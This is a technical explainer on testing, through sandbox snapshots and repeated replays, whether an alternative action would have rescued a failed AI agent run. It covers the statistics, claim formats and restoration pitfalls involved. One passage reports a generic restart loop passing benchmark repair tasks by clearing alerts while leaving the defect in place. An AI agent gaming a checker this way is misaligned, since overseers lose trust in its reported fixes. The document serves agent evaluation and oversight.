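# Testing whether an alternative action would have succeeded when outcomes are random

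## Why one replay does not settle what another action would have done

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works through tools. Given a task, it issues an action, such as a shell command or a database query, reads the result, called an observation, and issues the next action. The whole sequence of actions and observations is a run. The environment is whatever the actions touch, including files, processes, databases and other people's servers. A run stops when the agent declares the task finished or has used up its steps. A checker, usually a small program that inspects the final state of the environment, then records success or failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, represents a run as a list a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T with an outcome y that is 0 or 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and writes π for the policy,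 the rule by which the agent draws its next action from everything it has seen so far. The policy gives each possible action a probability, so an agent that returns to exactly the same situation may act differently.

A claim about what an untaken action would have done normally can't be checked by observation, because the world continued from the action the agent took. If the overseer (the person or system that must judge the claim) can restore the software environment to its state before that action, running the other action there gives evidence for or against the claim.

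### A restart, a rollback and a critic

Suppose an agent is on call for a web service that has started to return errors. It reads the logs and the configuration, then restarts the server at step 12. The errors come back. The agent tries a few more things and runs out of steps, and the checker, which sends test requests to the service, records a failure. A critic (an engineer or another model) then reads the log and objects that at step 12 the agent should have rolled back the configuration to the version from before that morning's change (action B), and that this would have succeeded.

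This situation is common. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this type on live clusters, with faults such as a wrong network port or a missing environment variable. Its checker examines both user requests and system state. For two of the tested agents, Claude Code and Codex, restarting deployments made up between 29% and 40% of state-changing commands. Restarts can be appealing even when they repair nothing. Clark and colleagues report that in an older benchmark, a generic restart loop could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place. Rollbacks are a natural alternative, since production faults often follow a change. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that keeps agents on duty under a stream of noisy alerts, includes faults caused by code or configuration changes.

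### How a replay is made

To test the critic's claim, the overseer needs the environment as it stood after step 11. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides that state into the files and running processes on the local machine and the data that remote services hold. Agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated container whose contents the operator can save at a given moment. Any number of branches can start from this saved copy, called a snapshot, without affecting one another. An environment is restorable to the extent that snapshots, or substitutes for them, bring back everything that affects the outcome.

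A replay has to restore more than the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some agent frameworks undo edits with the version-control program Git but leave the running processes unchanged. In the example, this would put the old configuration file back on disk while the server still has different settings in memory. Remote data are even harder to restore, because a snapshot of the sandbox does not include a database on someone else's machine.

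Without a snapshot, the overseer can rebuild the state from the log. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action from the beginning and verify that each observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the agent system, feed it the recorded model and tool responses until it reaches the chosen step, and run everything after that live.

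In a replay, the overseer starts from the restored state, executes action B instead of the restart, and adds the resulting observation to the agent's message history. The same agent then continues on its own until it finishes or runs out of steps, and the checker inspects the result. Step 12 is the branch point. Everything after action B is the continuation, and the agent that acts in it, including its model, prompt, sampling settings and step limit, is the continuation policy.

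Whether the critic's claim is true therefore depends on much more than action B. After the rollback, the agent still has to get the server to load the old configuration, notice whether the errors have stopped, and make no further changes if they have. It may do all of that in one replay, but in the next decide that the rollback was a mistake and reverse it.

### Why two replays of one action end differently

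A snapshot fixes the past of a run but not the random draws that come afterwards, which come partly from the agent (policy variance) and partly from everything else (environment variance).

The agent's share of the randomness is more surprising, because one setting should remove it. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at "temperature 0" the model should always choose the most probable token. Yet runs on hosted models still differ at this setting. Shah attributes this to floating-point rounding, which depends on the order of additions, and that order changes with the number of requests the server handles together. In Shah's tests, a local model with a fixed seed and a single stream of requests did replay exactly, so the obstacle is practical, but most agents of interest do not run that way.

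Tiny differences like these grow as a run continues. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

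Many tasks are solved on some attempts and failed on others. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt in one of the two test harnesses. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, so for about 37% of tasks, five attempts would give a mixture of successes and failures. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the same subtraction gives about 27%.

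Those runs all started from the beginning of the task. Restoring a saved state leaves less room for chance, but still plenty. Luan and colleagues, again at temperature 0, describe a web task in which three attempts shared an identical reconstructed history and then gave three different answers. There was no tool call in between, so the difference can only have come from the model. Canale and Soulis report a similar case in an environment that is deterministic by construction. Two of the models they asked to diagnose a failed run proposed the same replacement action, which was to look up a certain order at step 34. For each model's proposal, the agent succeeded in three of five continuations. An overseer with a single replay would have judged the proposal right or wrong largely by chance.

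The environment can also change between runs. In one case from Luan and colleagues, the original run received a normal response from Wikipedia's servers, but the replay received the error code for too many requests. Such disturbances are common in service repair. Clark and colleagues deliberately inject short ones that pass by themselves, such as a crashed component that the cluster reschedules. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the specialised repair agent Stratus repaired 78.5% of the failures without these disturbances and 61.1% with them.

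### What one replay is worth

Since action B can lead to either outcome, "would B have succeeded?" has no yes-or-no answer that repeated replays would all return. What B does have is a success probability: the chance that a replay of B from this branch point, under this continuation policy, ends in success. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which uses replay to train agents, defines the value of an action in just this way, as the average final score after the agent takes it and continues under a fixed policy. (How to put the critic's "would have succeeded" into such terms takes some care of its own.)

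Suppose that B's success probability is 0.8 if the critic is right and 0.5 if the critic is wrong. B can succeed even if the critic is wrong because the agent keeps working after the rollback and may find the real repair later. In *SREGym*, agents repaired the failure in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after an incorrect one. These averages over many problems don't give the success probability of any one action, but they make 0.8 and 0.5 seem reasonable for an example. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, even replaying the original step unchanged rescued 42.1% of the failed runs in one configuration.

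The overseer replays B once, and it succeeds. A success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the critic is right as if the critic is wrong, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the critic is right by 1.6. For an overseer who began undecided, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, and the probability that the critic is right rises from 50% to 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

If the replay fails, the factor is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the undecided overseer's confidence in the critic's claim drops to 29%. This is a larger change than a success produces, but it doesn't refute the critic, because B would fail in one replay out of five on average even if the critic were right.

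The table shows the same calculation for a few results, for an overseer who starts undecided and for one who initially gives the critic a 20% chance of being right. The calculation assumes that the replays are independent given B's success probability.

| Replays of B | Factor on the odds | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
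| One failure | 0.4 | 29% | 9% |
| One success and one failure | 0.64 | 39% | 14% |
| Five successes | 10.5 | 91% | 72% |

A success followed by a failure makes the critic's claim less likely than it was before any replays, because an even split is the expected result when the success probability is 0.5. A sceptical overseer who sees a single replay succeed should still think the critic is probably wrong.

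The factor would be larger if the success rates under the two hypotheses differed more. If the action succeeded only one time in twenty when the critic was wrong, a single success would multiply the odds by 16. One replay is weak evidence in the example because the agent often recovers anyway, and the overseer does not know in advance how often this happens.

### Estimates and the two ways of being wrong

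The overseer can only estimate the success probability, using the share of replays that succeeded. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true probability. For n independent replays of an action with success probability p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8, this is 0.40 for one replay, 0.18 for five and 0.08 for twenty-five. The critic's and a doubter's success probabilities differ by only 0.3, which is less than the typical error of a single replay.

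The formula requires p, which is unknown in practice, so people usually substitute the estimate. After one successful replay, the estimate is 1 and the calculated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The same happens whenever all the replays have the same outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) runs several branches from each saved state of a robot to find out whether an alarm was worth acting on. It avoids this problem by replacing the raw share of successes with a deliberately low value from the range that is plausible given the results, so that a few lucky branches do not count as proof.

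The overseer can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to accept a claim. A false confirmation is accepting a wrong claim, and a missed confirmation is failing to accept a right one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. They also use the term power for the chance of detecting a real effect, which is one minus the chance of a missed confirmation. In the example, an overseer who accepts the critic's claim whenever a single replay succeeds will confirm half of the wrong claims and miss a fifth of the right ones.

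A stricter rule does not help much by itself. If the overseer runs two replays and requires both to succeed, false confirmations fall to 25%, but missed ones rise to 36%. Requiring only one success out of two cuts missed confirmations to 4%, but then three-quarters of the wrong claims are confirmed. Reducing both errors together takes more replays. With ten replays and a requirement of at least seven successes, the overseer confirms 17% of the wrong claims and misses 12% of the right ones. Both error rates are lower than with a single replay, but 17% is still more than three times the 5% of false positives that Bjarnason and colleagues allow in the most lenient of their calculations.

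## Stating the claim so that replays can test it

The critic's objection that a rollback at step 12 "would have succeeded" leaves out how often the rollback should succeed and what the overseer should compare it with. People can mean at least three different things by this objection, and the same replays may support one of them and contradict another.

Write s for the restored state after step 11, including the message history, A for the restart, B for the rollback and π for the continuation policy. Let Y be 1 if the checker records success and 0 otherwise. B's success probability is then

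p_B = P(Y = 1 | s, do(B), π).

The notation do(B) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means that the overseer forces action B instead of waiting for the agent to choose it. p_A is the same quantity for the restart.

The threshold claim is p_B ≥ θ for a stated value θ. It matters to someone deciding whether to rely on B, for example by writing the rollback into the agent's standing instructions. A company that would rather wake an engineer than accept a failure rate above 20% would set θ at 0.8.

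The contrast claim is p_B − p_A ≥ δ for a stated margin δ. It matters to someone who wants to know whether the choice at step 12 made a difference, and so whether to train the agent to choose differently. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, if the rollback succeeds 85% of the time and the restart 80%, the threshold claim is true and the contrast claim is false. If the rates are 50% and 10%, the threshold claim is false and the contrast claim is true.

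The shared-randomness claim is about this run only. Let u stand for every chance event after the branch point, and let Y_A(u) and Y_B(u) be the outcomes of the two actions when chance falls that way. The recorded run had some particular luck u*, and the restart failed, so Y_A(u*) = 0. The claim is that Y_B(u*) = 1. A customer who wants compensation for this outage might well argue in these terms. Since nobody knows u* completely, the most that anyone can usually hope for is the probability

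r = P(Y_B(U) = 1 | Y_A(U) = 0),

where U is luck drawn at random.

### Why independent replays cannot settle the shared-randomness claim

Suppose the overseer has run so many replays that the success probabilities are beyond doubt: 40% for the restart and 60% for the rollback. Every possible course of luck belongs to one of four groups. Let a be the probability that both actions succeed, b that only the restart does, c that only the rollback does, and d that neither does. Then

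a + b = 0.4, a + c = 0.6, a + b + c + d = 1.

The restart fails in the last two groups, so c + d = 0.6 and r = c/0.6. The second equation gives c = 0.6 − a. Because the restart succeeds with probability 0.4, a is between 0 and 0.4. So c is between 0.2 and 0.6, and r is between 1/3 and 1.

Both extremes are possible. Suppose the only chance event is which of ten equally likely machines the cluster assigns to the server after step 12.

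| | Restart succeeds on | Rollback succeeds on | Rollback succeeds where restart fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | machines 1–4 | machines 1–6 | 2 of 6 machines |
| Second cluster | machines 1–4 | machines 5–10 | 6 of 6 machines |

An independent replay draws a new machine each time. In both clusters, the overseer sees 40% successes after the restart and 60% after the rollback, however many replays there are. But in the first cluster the failed run would probably have failed anyway, and in the second the rollback would certainly have saved it. (If the luck that decides the restart has nothing to do with the luck that decides the rollback, r is simply 0.6.)

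The same argument for any two success probabilities, with p_A below 1, gives

max(0, p_B − p_A)/(1 − p_A) ≤ r ≤ min(1, p_B/(1 − p_A)).

Sometimes this range is narrow enough to be useful. With p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.8, it runs from 0.6 to 1, so the rollback would more likely than not have rescued the run, however the two kinds of luck are related. If the restart never works, both bounds equal p_B, so the probability of rescue is exactly p_B.

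Anyone who wants a single number must add a model of how luck enters. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, write each new state as x′ = f(x, a, u), a fixed function of the old state, the action and some noise u. After observing a transition o, they keep the noise and change the action. The observation may not reveal the noise fully, so they average over the values that fit it:

P(x′ | x, a, o) = ∫ p(u | o) · 1(x′ = f(x, a, u)) du.

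They point out that several functions f can be consistent with the same transition probabilities, as the two clusters are. They aim to train agents with less noise, and any of these functions works for that purpose. But the choice of function can change the answer when the claim is about one run.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) measured how far an independent rerun can differ from the same-luck result. A language model configured an emulated 5G base station from an operator's written request, and the researchers then altered the request. They obtained the true same-luck result by rerunning the emulator with its original random seed. Over 100 test cases, an independent rerun missed the true data throughput by 0.28 on average. A method that inferred the luck from the recorded episode missed it by 0.15, even though it used a simplified simulator.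 An overseer of a live cluster has no such seed for most of what happens, and sharing randomness between branches requires special methods.

### Can a "would" claim be true when chance decides?

Some philosophers would deny that there is anything to settle about the shared-randomness claim. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek considers a coin that nobody ever tosses. (A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened.) He holds that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false. The circumstances may fix the chance of heads, but nothing fixes the result, because a toss with a fixed result would not be a matter of chance. He quotes a 1984 story by Robert Stalnaker in which two people argue about a coin that someone ran off with before the toss. Stalnaker concludes that neither of them is right, while Hájek concludes that both are wrong.

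Hájek argues that even a very high chance of success does not make "it would succeed" true. Suppose a 0.999999 chance of heads were enough to make "it would land heads" true. The same would hold for each of 100 million tosses, so the coin would land heads every time. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule the coin would not land heads every time, which is a contradiction. A second argument relies on David Lewis's 1973 treatment of "it would succeed" as equivalent to the denial of "it might not succeed". If the rollback might fail, then "it would succeed" is false. On this reading the critic is wrong whenever the rollback has any chance of failing, so the reading is no use to an overseer.

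Some theories resist this conclusion. Moss, in *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, discusses a dropped plate that a gust of air has a tiny chance of saving. She reports that "it would break" is still true on Lewis's theory, because the rescue would be a remarkable event of low probability. That defence barely helps the critic, since an agent that undoes a good rollback one time in five is not remarkable. Stefánsson (2017) proposes that basic facts about what would have happened make such claims true even when outcomes are random. But he calls these facts unobservable, and replays would not reveal them.

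Replays can help apply a standard proposed by Brian Skyrms, that a person's confidence in a "would" claim should equal the expected chance of the result, conditional on the action. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* illustrates this with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, each with probability 1/3. The expected chance of heads is (1/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.5, so one should have 0.5 confidence that the coin would land heads. In *The core theory of subjunctive conditionals*, Skyrms (2013) compared this kind of calculation with theories that evaluate a "would" claim by what happens in a selected possible situation, and found that both yield the same quantity.

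After five successes in a row, the undecided overseer from the earlier example gives the critic's figure of 0.8 a probability of 91% and the doubter's 0.5 the remaining 9%. Skyrms's rule weights each figure by its probability, so the overseer's degree of belief that the rollback would have succeeded is 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.77. If the critic is right, more replays can bring the probability of the critic's figure close to 100%, but the degree of belief that the rollback would have succeeded will settle near 0.8. Applied at the branch point, the rule makes no use of the luck in the recorded run, so it doesn't answer the customer's question about this particular outage.

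The chance in Skyrms's proposal must be the chance after forcing the action. *Subjunctive credence and statistical chance* illustrates why with a deadly disease that affects 10% of people. Of those who have it, 99% perform some act M, compared with 1% of everyone else. About 92% of people who perform M therefore have the disease, but performing M would not give it to someone who probably lacks it. An overseer can make the same mistake by estimating a rollback's chance of success from old logs. Agents may roll back mostly when they have already found a configuration fault, so their success rate partly reflects what they knew. A replay avoids this by forcing the rollback from one fixed state.

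### What the claim has to fix in advance

Threshold and contrast claims are about chances, so Hájek's objection does not apply to them. But p_B depends on more than the rollback, and a claimant who doesn't specify the other details in advance can pick favourable ones after seeing the results.

The most important detail is which agent continues after B. Continuing with the same agent tests a change to one decision and leaves the agent's habits as they are. This is the usual choice in training. For example, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) branches from selected steps of a software-repair run and has the same model finish each branch. Continuing with a stronger agent tests whether the task was still solvable after B, but it may hide how much the choice of action mattered for the original agent. If an expert repairs the service 97% of the time after a rollback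 and 95% after a restart, the choice at step 12 hardly affects the expert's success rate, even if the original agent's rates are 80% and 40%.

A third possibility is an agent that has read the critic's reasons. A note such as "this morning's configuration change broke the server" gives the agent a diagnosis as well as an action, and Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired far more failures after a correct diagnosis than after a wrong one. To separate the effect of the note from that of the action, the overseer can add the same note to the replays of the restart. If those replays improve just as much, the improvement came from the note rather than the alternative action.

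B needs exact wording. "Roll back the configuration" could mean a command that restores one file, or one that restores the file and reloads the server, and these may have very different success probabilities. In Li and colleagues' set-up, an action is a single tool call with all its arguments, such as a file edit or a shell command. If the critic means "roll back, reload, then leave it alone", B is a plan of several actions, and the overseer has to force all of them. The claim should also specify what happens to the agent's reasoning before the action. If the history contains "I will restart the server" followed by a rollback, the agent may treat the rollback as a mistake and correct it.

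A critic who has read the whole log can propose an action that nobody could have justified at step 12. This is harmless if the aim is to repair the service, but if the aim is to judge the agent's decision, the critic should choose B using only what the agent had seen by step 12.

The step limit alone can decide the result. If the original run had 30 steps, a replay from step 12 has 18 steps left after the replayed action. Giving each continuation 30 new steps would help B, but the restart might also have succeeded with more steps, since the original run failed by running out of them. Li and colleagues let their branches run until submission or a cap of 50 turns. They also tried stopping after 2, 4 or 8 steps and testing the unfinished code, which measures partial progress rather than final success.

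Success needs a definition that someone other than the claimant can apply. Li and colleagues define it as the final code passing tests the agent has not seen. In the example, the claim should state which requests the service must answer, and for how long. Shah allows any score between 0 and 1 but warns that a language model acting as judge adds its own noise. He recommends fixed rules for results that people need to trust.

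### One action, an average or the best of several

Sometimes the critic doesn't name a particular alternative, and only says that the agent should have done "something else". The claim then depends on how someone chooses the something else. Li and colleagues state this dependence exactly. They compare the recorded run's outcome R(τ) with the outcome R(τ̃) of one replay that starts with an alternative action ã. They draw ã from a rule q, which is the agent's own policy at a temperature of 0.7 with the original action excluded. Their Proposition 1 gives the average of the difference, for a step fixed in advance and a deterministic environment:

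E[R(τ) − R(τ̃)] = Q(s, A) − E_{ã∼q}[Q(s, ã)].

Here Q(s, a) is the probability that action a succeeds from state s, so Q(s, A) is p_A. The last term is an average over alternatives, weighted by how often q proposes each one.

Suppose the restart succeeds 40% of the time, the rollback 80%, and a change to the port number 10%. If a rule picks the rollback 70% of the time and the port change 30%, the alternatives succeed 59% of the time on average, and the restart looks worse by 19 percentage points. If the rule picks the rollback 20% of the time and the port change 80%, the average is 24%, and the restart looks better by 16 points, although no action's success rate has changed. A claim about an average therefore has to include the rule for picking alternatives, and readers can infer little from it about any single alternative.

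Excluding the original action from q also matters. If q were the agent's full policy, including the restart, the formula would give the "advantage" used in reinforcement learning, which compares an action with the agent's average behaviour. For an agent that restarts 90% of the time, this mostly compares the restart with itself, so the difference of 0.19 shrinks to 0.019.

An overseer who borrows the method has to estimate p_A from new replays of the restart (control replays), not from the recorded outcome. In training, a run enters the comparison whether it succeeded or failed, so its outcome is a fair sample of Q(s, A). An overseer usually investigates runs because they failed, in which case the recorded outcome is always 0. If both actions have a success probability of 0.6, comparing that 0 with replays of the rollback makes the rollback look better by 0.6 when it is no better.

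*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the best alternative instead of the average. A language model shown the failure proposes three corrections for a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. This is a sensible way to find a repair that works, but a poor test of blame when outcomes are random. If every proposal has a 40% chance of success, no better than the original action, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but they checked them by execution in only one of their four benchmarks, a set of Python programming tasks. In the other three, they used a prediction of the outcome instead of a replay.

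### Claims about a step

A critic may also claim that the run went wrong at step 12, without proposing an alternative. Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a tool for testing such claims. It offers five ways to intervene on a step, and after each intervention the agent makes all later decisions anew.

| Intervention | What changes | At step 12 of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent draws its action again from the same policy | It may restart again or do something else |
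| Action | The overseer forces an action | The rollback replaces the restart |
| Observation | The overseer replaces the tool's reply | The restart returns a clear error message |
| Context | The overseer edits the history | A misleading log line disappears |
| Policy | Another model takes over | A stronger agent handles step 12 and the rest |

Shah looks for the responsible step by resampling each step in turn, running the agent forward several times and measuring how much the chance of a bad outcome falls. But resampling an early step also resamples every later one. For example, an agent might read a log, choose a repair and write a summary. Only the choice of repair affects the outcome, and the agent gets it right 60% of the time. In the recorded run it chose badly. Resampling the choice makes 60% of the replays succeed. Resampling the first step does the same, because the agent then chooses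 its repair again. By this measure, reading the log looks as important as choosing the repair.

Under Shah's point-of-commitment rule, the cause is the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the replays) that excludes zero. Resampling the summary never makes the run succeed, so the rule correctly identifies the choice of repair as the cause.

In the broken-service example, the rule may not pick the step that the critic has in mind. A restart does little lasting harm, and the agent could still have rolled back at step 13 or step 20, so the latest step at which a new decision can rescue the run may come long after the restart. The rule also sets no minimum size for the effect. With enough replays, a 5% chance of rescue at step 28 would be enough for the rule to pick that step instead. Testing the critic's claim requires forcing the rollback at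 step 12, because resampling that step mixes the rollback with the agent's other choices. If the agent rolls back in 10% of its draws and restarts in the rest, the resampled success probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, barely above the restart's 0.4, even though the rollback is twice as likely to succeed.

Shah checked the tool only on small artificial models with a known cause. One model had three steps, with a decisive middle step, and the rule found that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Adding up single-step effects counts such shared blame twice, so Shah also computes Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that one could hold fixed. These came to 0.44 and 0.45, and the total was 0.909, close to the exact 0.91. The tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but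 not how often the rule finds the right step in long runs of real agents, where recovery is possible at many points. Shah's demonstrations use mocked agent tools, and agent tools with real side effects are out of scope.

### A template for the claim

A claim that replays can test has this form: "From state s, if the overseer forces action B and policy π continues for at most L steps, checker C will record success with probability at least θ." In a contrast claim, "with probability at least θ" becomes "with a probability at least δ higher than after action A under the same conditions".

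| Item | Broken-service example |
|---|---|
| State s | Sandbox, running processes and message history as they stood after step 11 |
| Original action A | The exact restart command from the log |
| Alternative action B | One command that restores the configuration from before that morning's change, without reloading the server |
| Agent's reasoning before the action | Removed for both A and B |
| Continuation policy π | The same model, prompt and sampling settings, with no note from the critic |
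| Step limit L | The 18 steps that remained in the original run |
| Checker C | The original test requests, all answered without error for ten minutes after the agent stops |
| Threshold claim | p_B ≥ 0.8 |
| Contrast claim | p_B − p_A ≥ 0.2, with p_A estimated from control replays |
| Outside the claim | Whether B would have succeeded under the luck of the recorded run |

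## Restoring the state and replaying the original action as a control

The claim about the rollback concerns state s, so an overseer who restores a slightly different state will measure the wrong success probability, however many replays they run. Li and colleagues give an exact standard for restoration. They call a sandbox forkable over h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of results from the saved and reloaded state as from the original state. Two replays may therefore end differently, as long as the probabilities of the results match those from the original state.

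Nobody can test every sequence of actions, so the overseer checks as much of the restored state as possible and then replays the original action to find problems those checks missed.

### Checking the restored state

The overseer makes these checks after restoring the state and before executing the rollback or the restart. What the checks can reveal depends on how the overseer restored the state.

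A snapshot restores files, memory and running processes without anyone having to know what they contain, but it doesn't show whether something is missing. Re-execution can be checked at every step by comparing each observation with the log, though it only works if the environment responds the same way twice. Canale and Soulis can require a byte-for-byte match because their environment, OpsWorld, keeps its whole state in one data structure, and every tool is a deterministic function of that state. OpsWorld simulates the back office of an online shop. They also store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data, of each task's starting state. The evaluation doesn't score a task if the task generator no longer reproduces its hash.

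Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, feeds recorded responses back to the agents. It compares each new request with the recorded request at the same position and ends the replay at the first mismatch. In 1,608 replays, all 6,159 reused steps matched their fingerprints. The agents therefore received the right history, but this check does not cover the state of the websites they were using.

An overseer with a snapshot can do something similar by opening a temporary branch and running a few harmless commands in it, such as reading the configuration file, listing the processes and sending one test request. The results should agree with the log. The overseer has to discard the branch afterwards because even harmless commands leave traces.

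### What a restored state can miss

Services outside the sandbox are the most obvious gap in restoring the state. Luan and colleagues point out that a stored response can show the agent that a write succeeded without recreating what it wrote. If the agent opened a support ticket at step 7, the ticket will appear in the history, but the agent may look it up during the live continuation and find nothing. They kept all 536 failures in their study, including any that depended on such outside data, so some of the variation they measured may come from missing data.

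Li and colleagues partly solve this problem by keeping a frozen copy of every software package a task may install. They also record the web requests that a task's tests make, return the stored responses during training, and exclude the task if a request has no match. Replaying responses is harder when testing an alternative action, because the alternative may make requests that the original run never made. For example, a rollback may download the old configuration from a company server, but a log of the restart contains no response to that request.

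The agent framework, the program that calls the model and stores its messages, has its own state, including counters, queues and caches. SymTrace restarts the framework and has it rebuild this state from the same inputs, rather than saving the state directly. This works only if the framework's internal steps are deterministic and the recording includes every input that affects them. If the agent has a limit of 30 steps, for example, a counter that wrongly restarted from zero after step 12 would allow 30 more steps instead of 18.

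The system clock can cause problems after a restore. If the overseer restores a morning snapshot in the afternoon and lets the clock jump forward, login tokens may have expired and overdue scheduled jobs may all start at once. If the overseer sets the clock back, outside servers may reject requests with old timestamps. OpsWorld avoids the problem by giving the agent a fixed date in its instructions.

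Errors of this kind can affect only one of the two actions. Suppose the rollback needs a login token that expired between the run and the replay, while the restart needs nothing from outside. The control replays of the restart will match the record, but the rollback will fail every time. More replays would only make the wrong answer look more certain. As Li and colleagues note, averaging over several continuations does not remove a systematic bias in the replay.

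### Clones that draw the same random numbers

A snapshot can also copy too much. Most programs that need random numbers calculate them from a value in memory, called the generator's state, which changes with every draw. A snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own memory) includes this value, so all branches from the snapshot draw the same supposedly random numbers in the same order until some outside input makes them diverge.

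In the earlier example, the restart succeeds on four of ten machines and the cluster picks the machine at random. If the snapshot includes the random number generator that makes this choice, every control replay runs on the same machine. The overseer then sees either ten successes or ten failures, and so estimates a success rate of 100% or 0% instead of the true 40%, with a calculated standard error of zero.

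Often the replays share only part of their luck. If the outcomes of any two replays have correlation ρ, the standard error of the estimated success probability is

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

If the original action has a success probability of p = 0.4 and the outcomes of n = 10 replays have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.36, compared with 0.15 for independent replays. The ten replays then provide about as much information as two independent ones.

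The logs may not reveal the problem. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider's computers make the random choices behind its text, so its messages differ between branches even when the environment's luck is identical. To avoid shared luck, the overseer has to give every generator a new starting value after loading the snapshot and before executing the action. This includes generators inside individual programs, which may keep their copied state even after the operating system has refreshed its own. One test is to have each branch create a random identifier in every program that matters. Duplicates mean that the branches share a generator's state. (Matching the luck of a restart replay and a rollback replay can be useful for comparing the two actions, but the overseer has to do it deliberately and change the luck from one pair to the next.)

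### Why the recorded failure cannot stand in for the control

Even after a perfect restoration, the overseer has to estimate p_A from control replays, since a run selected because it failed gives a biased estimate.

The failure is some evidence that the original action had a low success probability. Suppose that, among steps like this one, the original action has a success probability of 0.7 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half. Failures are three times as common in the second group (0.9 against 0.3), so after a recorded failure the odds are 3 to 1 that the probability is 0.1. The average success probability is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25. That is lower than the 0.4 expected before the run, but treating it as zero would still overstate the rollback's benefit by 25 percentage points.

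The error can be much larger. In a pilot with the model Qwen 3.8 Flash, Canale and Soulis found only three tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts. They restored each failed run to the step before its first irreversible action and replayed the agent's original action. The agent then succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of continuations. Recorded successes can mislead in the same way. Luan and colleagues reran the tasks from 54 successful runs three times each from the start, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

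*MASIF* measured this kind of recovery in seven combinations of agent system and benchmark. It studied local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome of a run. From the point of each error, one replay kept the original step and another replaced it with a correction by the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows four of the combinations, each with 50 failed runs.

| Agent system and benchmark | Rescued with the original step | Rescued with the correction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
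|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat on OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat on GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MrlX on BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The control indicates that almost all the rescues for MetaGPT were due to the correction, while most of those on GSMPlus would have happened anyway. Without it, the corrections on GSMPlus would have looked slightly more effective than those for MetaGPT. The control can't rule out that the corrections, which came from another model, supplied knowledge that the agents lacked. Replaying the original step can also turn a success into a failure. With the Magentic-One system on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, only 36.7% of the runs that had originally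 succeeded did so again when that step was replayed.

When the claim is that a run went wrong at a particular point, it helps to add a second control that replays the task from the beginning. *Before the Fall* compares the probability of failure from a given point in a run with the probability from the initial state. If the agent fails just as often from the beginning, the steps in between did not cause the failure. Of 25 failed runs by small local models, 13 had a point after the start where failure became more likely, 5 were already failures from the start, and 7 were too unstable under replay to classify.

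### How much of a repair survives the control

Canale and Soulis make the control part of the score in their benchmark ReplayRCA. A diagnosing model sees a failed run, including the fact that it failed, and names a step t and one replacement action a′. Five continuations follow the replacement, and five more follow the agent's own action a_t at the same step. The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

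(1/5) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Y_j(t, a_t), with j running from 1 to 5.

The replay discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to pass the agent information about what went wrong.

Canale and Soulis selected runs that failed consistently. Small models made 792 attempts at OpsWorld tasks, such as compensating customers for late deliveries or handling a product recall, and 124 attempts ended in a clean failure. After two more attempts at each failed task, they kept the 78 that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. They then restored each run to its first checkpoint, the step before the first irreversible action (such as a refund or an e-mail), and replayed the agent's own action five times. They kept a run only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. This left 62 runs, whose continuations succeeded 3.5% of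 the time on average.

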